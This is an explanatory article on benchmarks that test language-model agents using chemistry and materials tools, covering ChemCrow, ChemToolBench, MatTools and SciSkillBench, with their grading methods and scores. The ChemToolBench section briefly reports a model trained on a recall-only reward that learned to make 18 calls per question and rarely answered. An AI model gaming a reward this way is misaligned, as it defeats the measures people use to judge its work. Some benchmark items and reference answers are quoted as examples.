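# Benchmarks for scientific tool use by language-model agents in chemistry and materials research

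## How a language model uses scientific software, and what a benchmark of it consists of

Benchmarks for scientific tool use are sets of tasks that measure how well a language model can operate scientific software and instruments. In chemistry and materials research, these tools are databases of crystals, code libraries for handling molecular structures, simulation programs, planners that propose ways to make a compound, and laboratory robots. A language model by itself only produces text, so to compute an energy or pipette a sample, it needs a program that carries out the actions it writes and returns the results to it. The benchmarks score the model and this program together, as an agent.

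In *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026) surveyed agents that set up, run and interpret simulations of atoms and molecules. They counted 4 that first appeared in 2024, 17 in 2025, and 40 between January and early August 2026. Most of the 61 don't come with their own tests, and outsiders can try only five online without installing anything. Buyers and referees therefore have to rely mostly on the developers' claims and whatever shared benchmarks exist.

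### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. The model reads the task, writes its reasoning, and then writes a tool call, which is a request to run a script, query a database or move a robot arm. The program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on calls. The full record of messages, calls and results is called the agent's trajectory.

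Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this cycle its usual form. At step *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the sequence of its observations and actions so far. They added written thoughts as another kind of action. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and influences later actions. In simulation work, the agent's only evidence about a calculation is therefore the text that its tools have returned. If a program's output shows no sign of a problem, the agent has to suspect one without being prompted.

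Chemists adopted this design early. ChemCrow connected the model GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits ChemCrow with pioneering the design in the field.

### Three ways of offering tools

The oldest method is a fixed list of typed functions. A developer writes a function, such as one that relaxes a molecule to its lowest-energy shape, and describes it to the model with a name, a one-sentence explanation and the type of each argument (a structure file, a whole number for the charge). The model fills in the arguments. In the early agents that Dral and colleagues surveyed, the model mostly chose among such functions and set their parameters. The method scales badly. *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* (2026) notes in an appendix on agent tools that every added function lengthens the prompt and that each vendor has had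 its own format for the descriptions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in November 2024, standardises the format. A server holds the tools, and any agent program that supports the protocol can list and call them. The specification defines one kind of error for malformed requests and another for failed executions, such as when an input value is out of range. Execution errors carry enough detail for the model to correct the call and try again. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released a new version in July. The protocol is attractive to benchmark builders because they can wrap a chemistry program once and give every model the same tool.

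The remaining option is to give the agent a bare terminal on a computer with the software installed, where it writes its own commands and scripts. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines this class as agents that make progress through the commands they execute and the text those commands return. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose coding agents, work largely in this way. A terminal gives the agent everything a human user of the machine would have, so the agent can also make the same mistakes, such as syntax errors in an input file.

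Real systems combine these methods. The chemistry agent in *Magnolia* (2026) has MCP tools for the programs it uses routinely and command-line wrappers for the rest. Dral and colleagues also see a shift towards "skills", which are written procedures that a general coding agent retrieves as needed.

A score on any of these benchmarks depends on the scaffold and the machine as well as the model. The choice of interface can change it substantially. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models identical operations, once as MCP tools and once as typed commands. In a simulated household environment, the small open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands; on a simulated shopping site, MCP scored higher, 64.4 to 59.5. None of their environments involved chemistry software, and most of their models were small, so the size of the gap may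 not carry over to the strongest agents. For hardware, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a difference of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of terminal work.

### The software

Much of the field's software is open and centred on Python, as *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (Nasir, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) describes. The same packages recur from one benchmark to the next.

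| Kind of tool | Examples | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Materials databases | Materials Project, NOMAD, AFLOW, Crystallography Open Database | Store crystal structures with computed or measured properties |
| Structure libraries | RDKit for molecules, pymatgen for crystals | Read, edit and analyse structures in Python code |
| Quantum-chemistry and DFT programs | ORCA, Gaussian, PySCF, VASP; xTB for fast estimates | Compute energies, shapes and electronic properties |
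| Molecular dynamics programs | LAMMPS, GROMACS, Amber | Simulate the motion of atoms |
| Synthesis planners | AiZynthFinder | Work backwards from a target molecule to compounds on sale |
| Robot software | Opentrons simulator, PyLabRobot | Check or carry out the handling of liquids |

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate method for computing the energies and structures of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. It works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of following every electron. Nobody knows the exact form of one part of the energy, so DFT uses an approximate formula for it, called the functional. The results depend on which functional and other settings the user picks. OpenMX, a DFT program, lists calculations for silicon that give a lattice spacing of 5.35, 5.39 or 5.41 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), depending on one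 setting. The measured spacing is 5.43 Å. The same calculations give a band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, of 0.52 to 0.54 electronvolts, compared with a measured value of 1.17.

Molecular dynamics (MD) simulates how atoms move over time. At each step, the program computes the force on every atom using a fitted formula, a machine-learning model or DFT, then moves the atoms accordingly. A step usually covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Quantities such as density or diffusion rate are averages over very many steps, so a run that is too short or starts from a poor initial arrangement of atoms gives an inaccurate average.

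### One task from end to end

Suppose one small task in a benchmark is to compute the density of crystalline silicon from its entry in the Materials Project, a long-running US Department of Energy effort to compute the properties of materials in advance and publish them.

The task is an instruction with a definition of success. Here, it specifies the entry (mp-149), the unit (grams per cubic centimetre) and the file where the answer must appear. The environment consists of the tools and data available to the agent and the limits it works under. Here, it is a sealed container with Python, pymatgen and a saved copy of the entry, with no internet connection and a limit of perhaps twenty tool calls.

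The agent opens the entry. The Materials Project describes a cubic crystal in which each atom has four neighbours at 2.37 Å. In that arrangement the edge of the repeating cube is 4/√3 times the distance between neighbours, or about 5.47 Å, and the cube holds eight atoms of 28.09 atomic mass units each. So

density = (8 × 28.09 u) / (5.47 Å)³ ≈ 2.28 g/cm³.

The agent writes 2.28 to the file, which is the artifact it hands in. The benchmark's builders have stored a reference answer, also 2.28, where the agent cannot read it, and a grader compares the two. This grader is deterministic, meaning that it applies a fixed rule, here in a few lines of code. For a written report, the builders might instead use a model judge, a second language model that scores the text against a rubric (a list of requirements with points for each). The builders should also solve the task once themselves to prove that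 it can be passed. Every task in Terminal-Bench comes with a worked solution as well as an instruction, container and tests, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

The rule needs a tolerance, which is how far a number can be from the reference answer and still count as correct. Choosing one is difficult even for silicon. The measured lattice constant listed by PVEducation, 5.43095 Å, gives a density of 2.33 g/cm³. A tolerance of 1% around the database value of 2.28 rejects this answer, although it is closer to the density of real silicon. A tolerance of 3% accepts it, but also passes a model that recalls the textbook density without querying the database.

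Tolerances can also be too strict, so that correct answers are marked wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Chemical energies do have a conventional tolerance, 1 kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size changes a predicted equilibrium constant at room temperature by a factor of about five.

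### From single tasks to a score

The simplest summary is the success rate, the share of tasks on which the submission passes. Agents behave differently from run to run, however, so careful builders repeat each task. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate it for one task, from *n* attempts of which *c* were correct:

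pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains no correct one. With three correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 already 53%. The measure suits work in which someone can recognise the good attempt afterwards. A chemist who has no independent way of checking the number cares more about consistency, and for that Anthropic describes pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent that is right three times in four has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

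Partial credit replaces pass or fail with a fraction. In the silicon task, an agent might earn a third of the points for the right entry, a third for the right cell volume and a third for the density. This separates a near miss from a complete failure, but the score no longer measures how often the final answer was right.

A benchmark also has an aggregate score, usually an average over all tasks, which depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Dral and colleagues report that their own agent, Aitomia, succeeded on 99.6% of single, fully specified calculations, but on only 70.9% and 45.6% of tasks in two groups that left more decisions to the agent. Changing the proportion of each kind of task could move the average almost anywhere between 45.6% and 99.6%.

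### Why tests of chemical knowledge measure something else

Before agents, researchers usually tested a model's chemistry by asking it questions. ChemBench, the best known of these tests, has more than 2,700 questions. Liu and colleagues note that the strongest models outscore expert chemists on it, on average. That result does not show that such a model could do a chemist's computing.

ChemBench gives little support for that. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can often answer such questions by eliminating the wrong options, without reasoning through the chemistry. It also points out that GPT-4o scored 61% and o1, which was trained to reason at length, scored 64%, a small gap for models designed so differently. Harder questions would address both objections. *ChemInsight* (2026), a newer set, still finds consistently low scores among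 recent reasoning models.

Even a difficult question differs from a tool-use task, because it gives the model everything it needs to answer. The model doesn't have to prepare an input file, choose a method, diagnose a failed run or interpret output. Knowledge and skill with tools also don't always go together. A model that doesn't know the density of silicon can earn full marks on the task above by looking it up, and a model that can recite the theory of electron spin may still leave the spin setting of a calculation at its default.

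### Wrong results without errors, and questions with several answers

That spin setting is a good example of what makes these benchmarks hard to build. Liu and colleagues point out that a DFT calculation with the wrong spin state can still converge and return a plausible energy. Molecular oxygen, for example, has two unpaired electrons in its lowest state. PySCF treats all electrons as paired unless the input specifies otherwise, so an agent that overlooks the setting gets the energy of an excited state, more than 20 kilocalories per mole too high. *Magnolia*'s tools check each program's exit code and have a checkpoint for convergence, but this calculation would pass both because it converges and the program ends normally. The silicon task allows a similar error. The smallest repeating unit of the crystal contains two atoms and the cube contains eight, so an agent that divides the mass of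 two atoms by the volume of the cube gets 0.57 g/cm³ without a Python error. Simulations of moving atoms can go wrong without an error message in many more ways.

A grader with a reliable reference answer catches mistakes like these, but research tasks often have more than one defensible answer. If the silicon task had left out the entry number, an agent could reasonably have used Materials Cloud, where one entry has a lattice constant of 5.448 Å from a sample at 785 °C (2.31 g/cm³), or the Crystallography Open Database's *Information card for entry 1526655*, with 5.381 Å (2.39 g/cm³). Naming the entry leaves only one correct answer, but it also removes the choice of entry, which a researcher would have had to make.

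No such repair is available for larger artifacts. A molecule may have many workable syntheses, and a grader that accepts only the published one marks the others wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the two DeepSeek models they tested lost credit more often for routes that differed from the patent than for routes that were unusable. Anthropic's general advice is to grade what an agent produced and let it choose how to get there. For computational chemistry, Dral and colleagues also want separate marks for whether the procedure was valid, whether the agent executed it correctly, and whether the conclusions follow from what it computed. Their scheme would catch an agent that wrote down the textbook density from memory instead of computing it, which a check of the final number would miss. It also requires a person or a model to read the trajectory and judge the chemistry.

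## Early ways of scoring tool use: ChemCrow, ChemToolBench and MatTools

ChemCrow used chemists and a language model to grade the finished answer. ChemToolBench compares each tool call with a stored one, and MatTools runs the code that a model writes and checks the values the code returns. Later benchmarks still use all of these methods. Most of the models tested came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

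### ChemCrow: chemists and a model judge grade the answer

ChemCrow's 18 tools let GPT-4 search the literature, run Python, look up prices and patents, predict reactions, plan syntheses, check for explosives and send procedures to a robotic laboratory at IBM, among other things. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tools helped. They wrote 14 tasks with expert chemists and gave each one to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, prompting the latter to act as an expert chemist.

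The tasks covered synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. In one, the agent had to give a synthesis of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and its cost. In another, it had to find a molecule similar to paracetamol but without a certain group of atoms, state its price, and give a synthetic route if it cost more than 200 dollars.

Four chemists marked the answers out of 10 for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, and said which of the two answers they preferred. According to the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the developers hid which system wrote each answer by shuffling the answers and adding a step that rewrote ChemCrow's output as an ordinary assistant's reply. A separate copy of GPT-4, named EvaluatorGPT, also graded both systems. Its prompt cast it as a teacher and told it to consider only whether the answer addressed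 the task and whether the reasoning was sound overall.

The chemists clearly preferred ChemCrow, but EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher average. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports the chemists' accuracy scores as 9.24 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The chemists rated the two systems' reasoning about equally, as expected, since GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. They found GPT-4 on its own better only on easy tasks with well-known answers, such as the synthesis of paracetamol.

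One task called for a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up certain reactions. GPT-4 proposed six steps, several of them unnecessary, and the route did not lead to the catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single reaction with quantities, solvent, temperature and time, and IBM's robots made the catalyst in a synthesis that ChemCrow planned. EvaluatorGPT still gave GPT-4 the higher grade, on the grounds that GPT-4's answer showed "a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

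Bran and colleagues attribute the disagreement to EvaluatorGPT giving high marks to fluent, complete-looking text when it lacked the chemistry knowledge to answer the question itself, and so to grade the answer. They concluded that such a judge is unusable wherever factual accuracy matters. Their conclusion concerns a 2023 model grading from its own knowledge. Later evidence on model judges comes mostly from an easier setting, in which the judge can compare the answer with a reference.

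The chemists' marks are more credible, but they measure little of the tool use itself. Because of the rewriting step, the chemists graded a tidied answer and not the trajectory, so a wrong tool call didn't lower the mark if it did no harm to the answer. Running each task only once also hides a lot of variation. The developers ran one task five times, asking ChemCrow to predict the products of a reaction with two different palladium catalysts and explain the difference. The tools returned the right products every time, but in two of the five runs GPT-4 misread the notation for one product and explained the wrong mechanism. In the preprint, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) report marks of 9 or more out of 10 on this task, for both systems and from both kinds of grader, so the marks gave no indication of that failure rate.

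Fourteen tasks are also too few to show that tools help in general. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) describes an improved agent built on ChemCrow and a much wider test, with both specialised tasks and general chemistry questions. The agent did not consistently beat the same models without tools. Human marking also takes hours of experts' time for every new model, so nobody can use it to keep a running comparison.

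### ChemToolBench: a program compares the calls with a reference

A program can mark thousands of tool calls if it has the correct calls to compare them with. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach for ChemToolBench, which they introduced in *CheMatAgent*. They collected 137 tools from five open-source packages, 82 of them from pymatgen, and rewrote them with uniform names and descriptions.

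They then wrote each question after the tool calls that would answer it. For a question that needs one call, they gave a language model a tool and some realistic inputs, many taken from PubChem, a public database of compounds. The model made up a call and then, given a second prompt, wrote a user's question that the call would answer. For questions that need more than one call, the model picked several related tools, built a chain of calls step by step, and then wrote the question. The team ran the chemistry calls to confirm that they worked, checked the pymatgen calls by hand, and reviewed the finished questions.

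The chemistry part has 10,441 questions with one tool call and 2,023 with several, and the materials part has 15,742 and 1,623, respectively. Most of these questions are for training. Researchers usually report results on a chemistry test set of 200 questions. Chains in the chemistry part run from two to six calls and average 3.15.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, reconstructed the scoring rules from the released code. There are five scores:

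- **Format** is the share of calls that the program can parse.
- **Tool** compares the names of the tools with those in the reference chain.
- **Parameter** compares the arguments, with partial credit, so a call with two of three arguments right earns two thirds.
- **Return** compares the values that the calls produced.
- **Pass rate** is the share of final answers that a model judge finds consistent with a reference answer.

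For tools, parameters and returned values, the benchmark reports precision, recall and their combination F1. For the choice of tool,

precision = matching calls / calls the agent made,
recall = matching calls / calls in the reference chain,
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Scoring precision discourages an agent from calling every tool. When Dariani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for recall alone, it learned to make 18 calls per question. Its recall reached 98%, but its precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of cases it used up its budget without giving an answer.

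#### A valid solution that scores zero

The weakness of matching is that the reference contains only one way to solve the problem. Suppose a question asks for the molecular weight of (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol. This question is made up, but the tools are from the benchmark. In the reference chain, one call looks up the compound's PubChem number, 612298, and a second uses that number to fetch the weight, 217.06.

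Another agent works out the formula, C₈H₉BrO₂, from the name and passes it to a tool that adds up atomic weights. It also gets 217.06, with one call instead of two. Its call matches neither reference call, so precision, recall and F1 for the choice of tool are all 0, and so is the parameter score. At most one of the two reference return values can match. An agent that makes both reference calls but then mistypes the weight as 271.06 in its answer receives full marks for tools, parameters and returned values. Only the pass rate ranks the agent with the correct answer higher.

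Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a multi-step task can have several valid paths. They attribute this to calls whose order can be swapped, and they reorder such calls when preparing training data. Reordering doesn't help the agent in the example, because that agent used a different tool.

In practice, the benchmark's questions often prevent this by dictating the route, because each question was written after its chain. The actual question about this compound includes instructions to retrieve the PubChem number and then use it to obtain the weight. This makes matching fairer, for the same reason as naming the database entry in the silicon task, but the agent no longer has to plan anything.

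Reference values can also go out of date, because ten of the 55 tools in the chemistry part query live web services whose answers change. Dariani and colleagues removed 57 of the 1,623 training questions and 4 of the 200 development questions because their reference answers could no longer be reproduced, but left the test set unchanged. If the test answers have gone out of date at similar rates, an agent that reports exactly what the tools return would now lose marks on between four and seven of the 200 test questions.

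#### Scores, and what better matching is worth

In the tests published in June 2025, GPT-4o-mini passed 86.9% of the questions that needed a single tool call, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 80.3%. On questions that needed several calls, they passed 58.0% and 57.0%. Much of the drop comes from the number of calls, since a model that gets each step right 87% of the time would complete 3.15 independent steps about 64% of the time.

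CheMatAgent, the agent that Wu and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, tries to reduce such errors by exploring several chains of tool calls and keeping the best. One model proposes the next tool, another fills in the arguments, and two more score the steps and the final answer. Dariani and colleagues replaced the four models and the search with a single small model. They first trained it to imitate the reference chains, then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for calls that matched the reference chains.

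| Model and method | Published | Tool F1 | Return F1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | June 2025 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2025 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on reference chains | June 2025 | 92.7 | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CheMatAgent's search (best pass rate) | June 2025 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on reference chains | August 2026 | 94.8 | 88.2 | 69.5 |
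| The same, plus reinforcement learning | August 2026 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 64.0 |

The pass rates from the two papers are not strictly comparable because Wu and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge, while Dariani and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The scaffold also affects scores. On the same 200 questions, Qwen-2.5-7B without extra training had a tool F1 of 50.6 in the first paper and 85.6 in the second.

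Within each paper, though, models that matched the reference calls better sometimes answered fewer questions correctly. In the 2025 paper, the trained Llama model matched the calls far better than GPT-4o-mini but passed slightly fewer questions. In the 2026 paper, reinforcement learning raised Llama's tool F1 by about one point but lowered its pass rate by 5.5 points. That drop is 11 questions out of 200, so chance may explain part of it, and with Qwen-2.5-7B both scores rose. But the reward did not depend on the final answer, so nothing in that stage of training kept answers from getting worse. Call-matching scores help show where an agent goes wrong, but they are a poor measure of whether a chemist would get the right number at the end.

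### MatTools: tests run the code that a model writes

A grader can also run the model's code and check the result, instead of comparing calls. *MatTools* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; December 2025 version) does this for pymatgen, a Python library for crystal structures. It pairs a very large multiple-choice test with a small set of programming tasks.

#### The multiple-choice questions

A program called RepoAgent split pymatgen into 7,192 pieces of code, mostly single functions and classes. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each piece, then wrote up to five questions about the code and up to five about the description. This produced 69,225 four-option questions, about half on code and half on the descriptions. In a typical code question, a function name or keyword is blanked out of a passage, and the model being tested has to choose the missing part.

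General-purpose models answered between 74% and 83% of questions correctly. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had the best result on the full set of code questions, at 84.3%. Three models specialised in chemistry and materials did much worse. ChemDFM scored about 31%, ChemLLM less than 0.2% and Darwin 0.01%.

Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that general models outperform specialised ones at this kind of work. The two lowest scores are below the 25% that blind guessing would give, so they don't show a lack of knowledge. Those models mostly failed to put their answers between the required tags, and the grader counted any untagged reply as wrong. The specialised training may have caused this problem. Asked to define a grain boundary, the surface where two crystals meet in a solid, Darwin replied "2.39883", while the general model it was built from gave a correct definition.

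The answer key may also contain errors. The team checked all the questions for format and completeness, but that doesn't establish that the answers are correct. Half of the questions are about descriptions that Gemini wrote, so a model scores well on them when its answers match Gemini's interpretation of the code. The questions test knowledge, so this half of MatTools involves no tool use.

#### From unit tests to tasks

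The practical half starts from unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that a library's developers use to check that one function still works. It sets up an input, calls the function and compares the result with a stored value. It therefore contains a problem, a working solution and a reference answer, which are the parts of a benchmark task that take the most work to produce.

The team took the test files of pymatgen-analysis-defects, an add-on for studying defects in crystals, such as a missing atom or an extra one squeezed between the others. GPT-4o turned each test into a written problem, a list of expected properties with their values and data types, and a script to check them. Two doctoral students reviewed and corrected the results. The final set has 49 problems covering 138 properties. A problem might involve, for example, an extra atom at a particular site in gallium nitride.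 Five outside specialists rated the problems 4.5 out of 5 for quality and 4.7 for realism.

The model writes a Python function for each problem. The grader runs each function in a sealed container and counts how many of the 49 functions return a result and how many of the 138 properties are right. The table gives averages over three attempts. The model versions date from January 2024 to early 2025.

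| System | Functions that run | Correct properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o with pymatgen's official documentation | 56% | 24% |
| GPT-4o with documentation written by Gemini | 67% | 40% |
| GPT-4o with LightRAG, which searches a graph of the code | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4o with several searches per problem and reranking | 68% | 34% |
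| GPT-4o with Gemini's documentation and repeated correction | 85% | 55% |

Five of these systems use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the problem and adds them to the prompt. The choice of texts mattered more than the sophistication of the search. Searching Gemini's descriptions worked better than searching the official documentation, perhaps because the descriptions include more examples of how to call each function. The two elaborate retrieval systems did worse than a plain search of those descriptions.

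The last row is the only one where the model saw the result of running its code and could try again. This agent loop added 15 points. The other rows measure how well a model writes a program in one attempt, which no current coding agent has to do. GPT-4o's low scores are therefore a poor guide to what an agent with a terminal could do on these tasks, even without considering newer models.

Keeping the two counts separate was informative. When the team sorted 748 failures by cause, they found that GPT-4o on its own failed most often because it had not imported the right modules. The system with repeated correction removed most of these errors. About half of its remaining failures came from code that ran but computed the wrong thing, so the model had no error message to act on.

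#### What a unit test leaves out

With unit tests, any program that returns the right values passes, so an agent is not penalized for choosing different functions from the ones the developers used. The values must also have the right data type, so a correct number in the wrong kind of Python object fails.

The reference answer, however, is whatever the developers stored when they wrote the test, which was meant to detect changes in the software. Passing shows that the model can get pymatgen to produce its usual output, but not that the method suits the material or that the value agrees with experiment. The problem statement already specifies which defect to study and which property to compute. All 49 problems also come from a single add-on, so they leave out most of pymatgen, and none requires the agent to run its own DFT calculation or simulation.

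The tests are also public. Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that the models could not have memorised them, because the models' training data ended before or around the release of the library versions used in the benchmark, in July and August 2024, and because the scores were low. This argument is reasonable for GPT-4o, but a model trained in 2026 may well have had the test files, including the expected values, in its training data, which would make a high score harder to interpret.

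## SciSkillBench: the same kinds of task with more and with less instruction

The MatTools problems all specify the calculation in similar detail, so their scores cannot show how much a model depends on instruction. SciSkillBench varies the amount of instruction across 116 tasks in materials science and chemistry. Half name the functions or steps to use, and the other half leave more of that for the agent to work out. Huang, Chen and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2025 in *CASCADE*, which also presents an agent of the same name.

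### What the tasks cover

| Category | Tasks | Databases and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 22 | Materials Project, Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, OQMD, Materials Data Facility, MPContribs, Matminer, OBELiX, GMAE |
| Data analysis | 24 | pymatgen, Matminer, SMACT, Materials Project, OBELiX |
| Data management | 4 | pymatgen-db, MongoDB |
| Data processing | 26 | RDKit, pymatgen, Matminer, Magpie, Robocrystallographer, enumlib, spglib, Materials Project, OBELiX |
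| Simulation | 32 | xTB, ORCA, ASE, LAMMPS, CHGNet |
| Specialised models and toolkits | 8 | CHGNet, MACE, mlip |

The first four categories contain 76 data tasks, and the last two contain 40 computation tasks. In a typical data task, the agent uses RDKit to count the fragments in a molecule, or finds the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database numbers that match a Materials Project entry. In one of the simulation tasks, it uses xTB to twist an ethane molecule through a full turn in 72 steps and reports the difference between the highest and lowest energies. CHGNet and MACE are machine-learning models that estimate the energy of a structure and the forces on its atoms much faster than DFT does.

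Some tasks only require the agent to adapt an example from a package's documentation. Others have no documented solution, involve packages too new to appear in most models' training data, or rely on documentation that no longer matches the code.

Each task is a structured record containing the query, the input and output types, the answer, an absolute tolerance (a fixed amount, not a percentage), the unit, and a worked solution as code or a procedure. It also lists sources, documentation links and notes. The agent receives the query with the required format and unit, and a deterministic grader compares its output with the stored answer. Huang and colleagues require a near-exact match for database lookups and allow a wider tolerance for simulations, whose results vary slightly from run to run.

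In every sample record in the paper's appendix, the query field holds two wordings, one for each level of instruction. The suite's 116 tasks therefore appear to be 58 problems, each counted twice. The totals fit this reading, since each level has 58 tasks and every category has an even number. Pairing makes the comparison between levels much cleaner, because only the instructions change while the calculation and the answer stay the same. It also means that the suite has about half the variety of 116 separate problems.

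### One question at both levels

One problem concerns the reaction of sodium oxide (Na₂O) with titanium dioxide (TiO₂) at 600 K. The agent has to find the product with the most negative change in Gibbs energy (ΔG). A reaction with a negative ΔG can proceed on its own. The agent returns the product's formula and ΔG in kilojoules per mole, to four decimal places.

In pymatgen, this takes three steps. The first is to fetch the energies of the known compounds of sodium, titanium and oxygen from the Materials Project and adjust them to 600 K with the GibbsComputedStructureEntry class, because the database's DFT energies are for absolute zero. The second is to build a phase diagram, which shows which compounds are stable at each composition. The third is to use the InterfacialReactivity class to vary the ratio of the two oxides and find what each mixture would turn into and how much energy the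 reaction would release.

| Part of the problem | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactants, temperature, output format | Given | Given |
| Software | pymatgen | pymatgen's "built-in functionality" |
| Phase diagram | Build one | Build a "suitable" one |
| Adjustment to 600 K | Names GibbsComputedStructureEntry | Not mentioned |
| Reaction between the oxides | Names InterfacialReactivity and says to model an interface | Not mentioned |
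| Choice of product | Find ΔG for all the stable phases, then take the most negative | Implied by the question |

If the question doesn't name the temperature class, an agent can easily make an error that produces no warning. An agent that builds the phase diagram from unadjusted energies still gets a plausible ΔG, but for absolute zero. Its only hints to adjust the energies are the temperature in the question and the word "suitable".

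Leaving out InterfacialReactivity makes the question less definite. A ΔG per mole depends on how the reaction is written, and doubling every coefficient doubles it. The product with the most negative ΔG per mole may also differ from the one with the most negative ΔG per atom. Naming the class removes this ambiguity, because its output includes a value in kilojoules per mole for each reaction as pymatgen writes it. At Level 1, an agent that balances the equation by hand could fail even if its chemistry is sound.

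In other problems, the Level 0 and Level 1 wordings are more alike. In one that runs a MACE model on aspirin, Level 1 omits three function names but keeps the name of the online repository, the file names and the batch size. In another, the agent computes the formation energy of Ti₃AlC₂ with CHGNet, and the Level 1 query still includes the warning that CHGNet has no built-in method for this and that the agent must find and relax all the related structures. Huang and colleagues compare Level 0 queries to those of computational scientists and Level 1 queries to those of experimental scientists, but an experimentalist would rarely write anything so specific. The gap in scores between the levels therefore probably underestimates how much a vague request would lower scores.

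### The systems tested

CASCADE is a group of agents that all use the same language model. The benchmark tests its main part, DeepSolver, which works in four steps:

1. One agent searches the web for documentation and example code, then writes a program.
2. A second agent installs the packages and runs the program once.
3. If the program fails, three debugging agents work on it in parallel. They can search the web again, list the functions inside an installed package, or map how its parts connect.
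4. A final agent chooses the best result, with a preference for answers on which several debugging agents agree.

None of CASCADE's 16 tools is specific to chemistry. The full system can remember past solutions and ask the user for guidance, but the developers turned off both features for the benchmark.

DeepSolver was compared with three simpler arrangements. In the first, the model writes a program from memory and runs it once, without searching or debugging. The second adds web search and repeated debugging, but lacks DeepSolver's parallel debuggers and its tools for inspecting packages. The third is Claude Code with its built-in tools, running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

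Nine models, eight of them from OpenAI, ran in DeepSolver and in the first two arrangements. With Claude Code, that makes 28 configurations. The nine models also ran in two reduced versions of DeepSolver, bringing the total to 46. Every configuration attempted each of the 116 tasks three times, for a total of 16,008 runs.

### What agents scored

The table gives the share of correct runs, in per cent, as published in December 2025.

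| Model and method | All tasks | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one unaided attempt | 35.4 | 39.5 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5, search and debugging | 89.7 | 94.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5, CASCADE | 93.3 | 96.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 82.5 | 90.2 | 74.7 |
| o3, search and debugging | 80.8 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| o3, CASCADE | 91.8 | 97.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, search and debugging | 45.7 | 55.8 | 35.0 |
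| GPT-4.1-mini, CASCADE | 72.8 | 76.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, search and debugging | 34.1 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, CASCADE | 64.4 | 72.1 | 57.2 |

Search and debugging helped GPT-5 far more than the extra instructions did. It got 39.5% of runs right when it had the function names but only one unaided attempt, and 84.8% when it could search and debug but didn't have the names. Removing the names lowered its score by between 6 and 10 points, depending on the method.

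Claude Code lost more, about 15 points. The experiment cannot show whether the model or the scaffold was responsible, because Sonnet 4.5 ran only in Claude Code and none of the other models did. The same problem affects any comparison of Claude Code's overall score with CASCADE's.

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues compare CASCADE's score of 93.3% with the 35.4% that GPT-5 scored unaided. Ordinary search and debugging accounts for 54 of the 58 points between them. The rest of CASCADE's design adds 3.5 points for GPT-5, or 12 more correct runs out of 341, which could be due to chance. The evidence that it helps is much stronger for weaker models. All nine scored higher in CASCADE than with ordinary search and debugging alone, GPT-4.1-mini by 27 points and Qwen3-Coder by 30.

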